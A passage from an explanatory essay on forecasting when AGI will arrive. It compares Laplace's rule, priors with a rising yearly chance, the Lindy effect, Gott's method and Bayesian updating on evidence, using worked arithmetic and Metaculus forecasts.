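The flat prior affects the forecast as much as the rising chance does. If the forecaster gives the scale c half a virtual success instead of a whole one, the exponent in the formula drops from 2 to 1. She then gets T/(T + t) and a ten-year chance of 12.5%, exactly as under the time-invariant rule (own arithmetic). Someone who objects to both the constant chance and Laplace's virtual success could therefore end up with Laplace's forecast.

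Assuming that the chance of AGI rises each year can even lower the forecast. Suppose two people in 1956 both gave AGI even odds of arriving within X years. The first assumed a constant unknown rate, so she put the probability of no AGI after u years at X/(X + u). The second assumed a rate rising in proportion to time, so she put it at X²/(X² + u²). The table shows their forecasts after 70 years without AGI (own arithmetic).

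| Time within which AGI had even odds in 1956 (X) | Chance by the end of 2036, constant rate | Chance by the end of 2036, rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 7.7% | 16.9% |
| 100 years | 5.6% | 9.1% |
| 300 years | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 years | 0.9% | 0.1% |

With X = 300, the second person expected most of the successes to come late in the 300 years, and 2036 is still early. The two forecasts are equal when X is about 180 years. Dropping the constant chance makes AGI look closer only to people who didn't think it was very far away to begin with, though critics of the assumption often expect it to do so in general.

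### Why a longer past can still mean a longer future

Under the constant-chance rule, every year without AGI lengthens the expected wait. Ord shows that a rising chance often doesn't reverse this, even though each failed year would then bring researchers closer to success.

The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have a longer future the longer they have already lasted. A book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. Applied to AGI, the effect would mean that the longer we have gone without it, the longer the remaining wait is likely to be.

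Ord explains the effect by saying that observers learn how robust the thing was all along, whereas people often say that survivors become more robust with age. Laplace's yearly estimate also falls because observers are learning about p, which itself stays the same.

He then lets the risk grow as a power of time, with a flat prior on its scale. Over long periods, the chance of survival still follows a power law, with an exponent one more than the power at which the risk grows. A constant risk gives an exponent of 1, and a risk proportional to time gives 2, as in the calculation for AGI. Even if the risk grows as a high power of time, a longer past implies a longer expected future.

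In the AGI example, the rate c × T rises with T, but the forecaster's average estimate of c after T failed years is 2/T², which falls faster than T rises. Her estimate of the current rate is the product, 2/T, which was 1 in 5 per year after ten failed years and is 1 in 35 after seventy. If there is still no AGI at the end of 2036, her median further wait will have grown from 29 years to 33, and her median date will have moved from 2055 to 2069 (own arithmetic).

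The average further wait under this rule is 70 years, equal to the time already passed, whereas under the constant-chance rule it is infinite. Ord points out that people who say a thing's expected future equals its age sometimes mean the average and sometimes the median. No single power law makes both equal to the age, because the average equals it only with an exponent of 2 and the median only with an exponent of 1.

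The effect disappears over long periods if the risk grows exponentially, which Ord suggests is one reason it doesn't apply to human lifespans. If the risk of AGI arriving grows by 4% a year, the median wait settles at about 17 years, however long the record of failure becomes (own arithmetic). The effect also fades if the forecaster is certain that the scale of the risk is above some minimum, because her estimate can't fall below it.

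Ord also reports a test of Gott's assumption that an observer arrives at a random time. In 1993 Gott used it to give 95% intervals for the runs of 44 Broadway plays. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their intervals. For 313 world leaders, 94% of the intervals were correct. Applied to AGI after 70 years without it, the method gives a 95% interval from late 2028 to about the year 4756 (own arithmetic). Intervals this wide may be little help with a decision, even if nearly all of them are correct.

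A rule can also be right on average and badly wrong now. Suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2036, and someone has predicted every year since 1956 that the remaining wait will equal the time already passed. Her predictions up to 1996 would have been too early and those after it too late, in equal numbers. At the end of 2026 she would have predicted 2096, which is 60 years too late (own arithmetic). Ord shows that this balance between early and late predictions holds for any lifespan, but warns that it doesn't make the estimate a good one. A forecaster who has information about the pattern of risk can do much better.

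### Evidence of how close AGI is

Laplace's rule deliberately leaves out how much work remains before AGI, which would be the most useful information for estimating the chance per year. Using a chance that rises over time doesn't fix this, because the rise follows an assumed schedule of progress, whether or not any took place.

Epoch AI notes that Davidson's framework is unsuitable when people know how much of the way to a goal they have come. That fraction is hard to measure for AGI. Weak AI systems are not conclusive evidence that AGI is far away, because a single discovery could lead to very rapid improvement. Davidson accepts that someone who could measure both the distance to AGI and the speed of progress might justify a very low probability of AGI, though the same measurements could also justify a very high one.

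People who use this evidence now expect AGI far sooner than the rule implies. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecasts were August 2028 for a weaker version of AGI and October 2032 for a stronger one. Each version has its own conditions for success, so neither date is a forecast for AGI as Davidson defines it. The median date under Laplace's rule is 2097, and assuming that the chance per year rises in proportion to time brings it forward only to 2055. Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, which puts his median after 2100.

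These gaps can arise without any arithmetic mistake, because strong enough evidence can move a forecast decades away from the prior. A chance of 10/81 by the end of 2036 corresponds to odds of 10 to 71. By Bayes's theorem, moving from there to even odds requires evidence that is 71/10, or about seven, times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it does not.

She might think, for example, that AI would look about as capable as it did in 2026 in 70% of the cases where AGI arrives by 2036, but in only 10% of the cases where it doesn't. Her probability of AGI by 2036 would then rise from 12.3% to almost 50%. If the two figures were 70% and 35%, it would rise to only 22% (own arithmetic).

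The strength of evidence a forecaster needs to reach 50% depends on her starting probability. If she starts from the 23.4% given by a rising yearly chance, the evidence need only be about three times likelier if AGI is near than if it is not. If she starts from the 2.6% given by a first-trial probability of 1/300, it must be 37 times likelier. Laplace's rule gives only a 6/77 chance, or 7.8%, by the end of 2032, so if she starts there, the evidence must be about twelve times likelier to match the Metaculus date of October 2032, read as a median (own arithmetic).

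Several weaker pieces of evidence can together raise the odds by a factor of seven. Three findings that are each twice as likely if AGI is near would multiply the odds by eight, but only if they are independent given whether AGI is near. High scores on three similar tests usually are not independent in this way, since the same improvement in a model can raise all of them. A forecaster who has already assumed a rising chance per year because AI systems have improved would count that improvement twice by also using it to multiply the odds.
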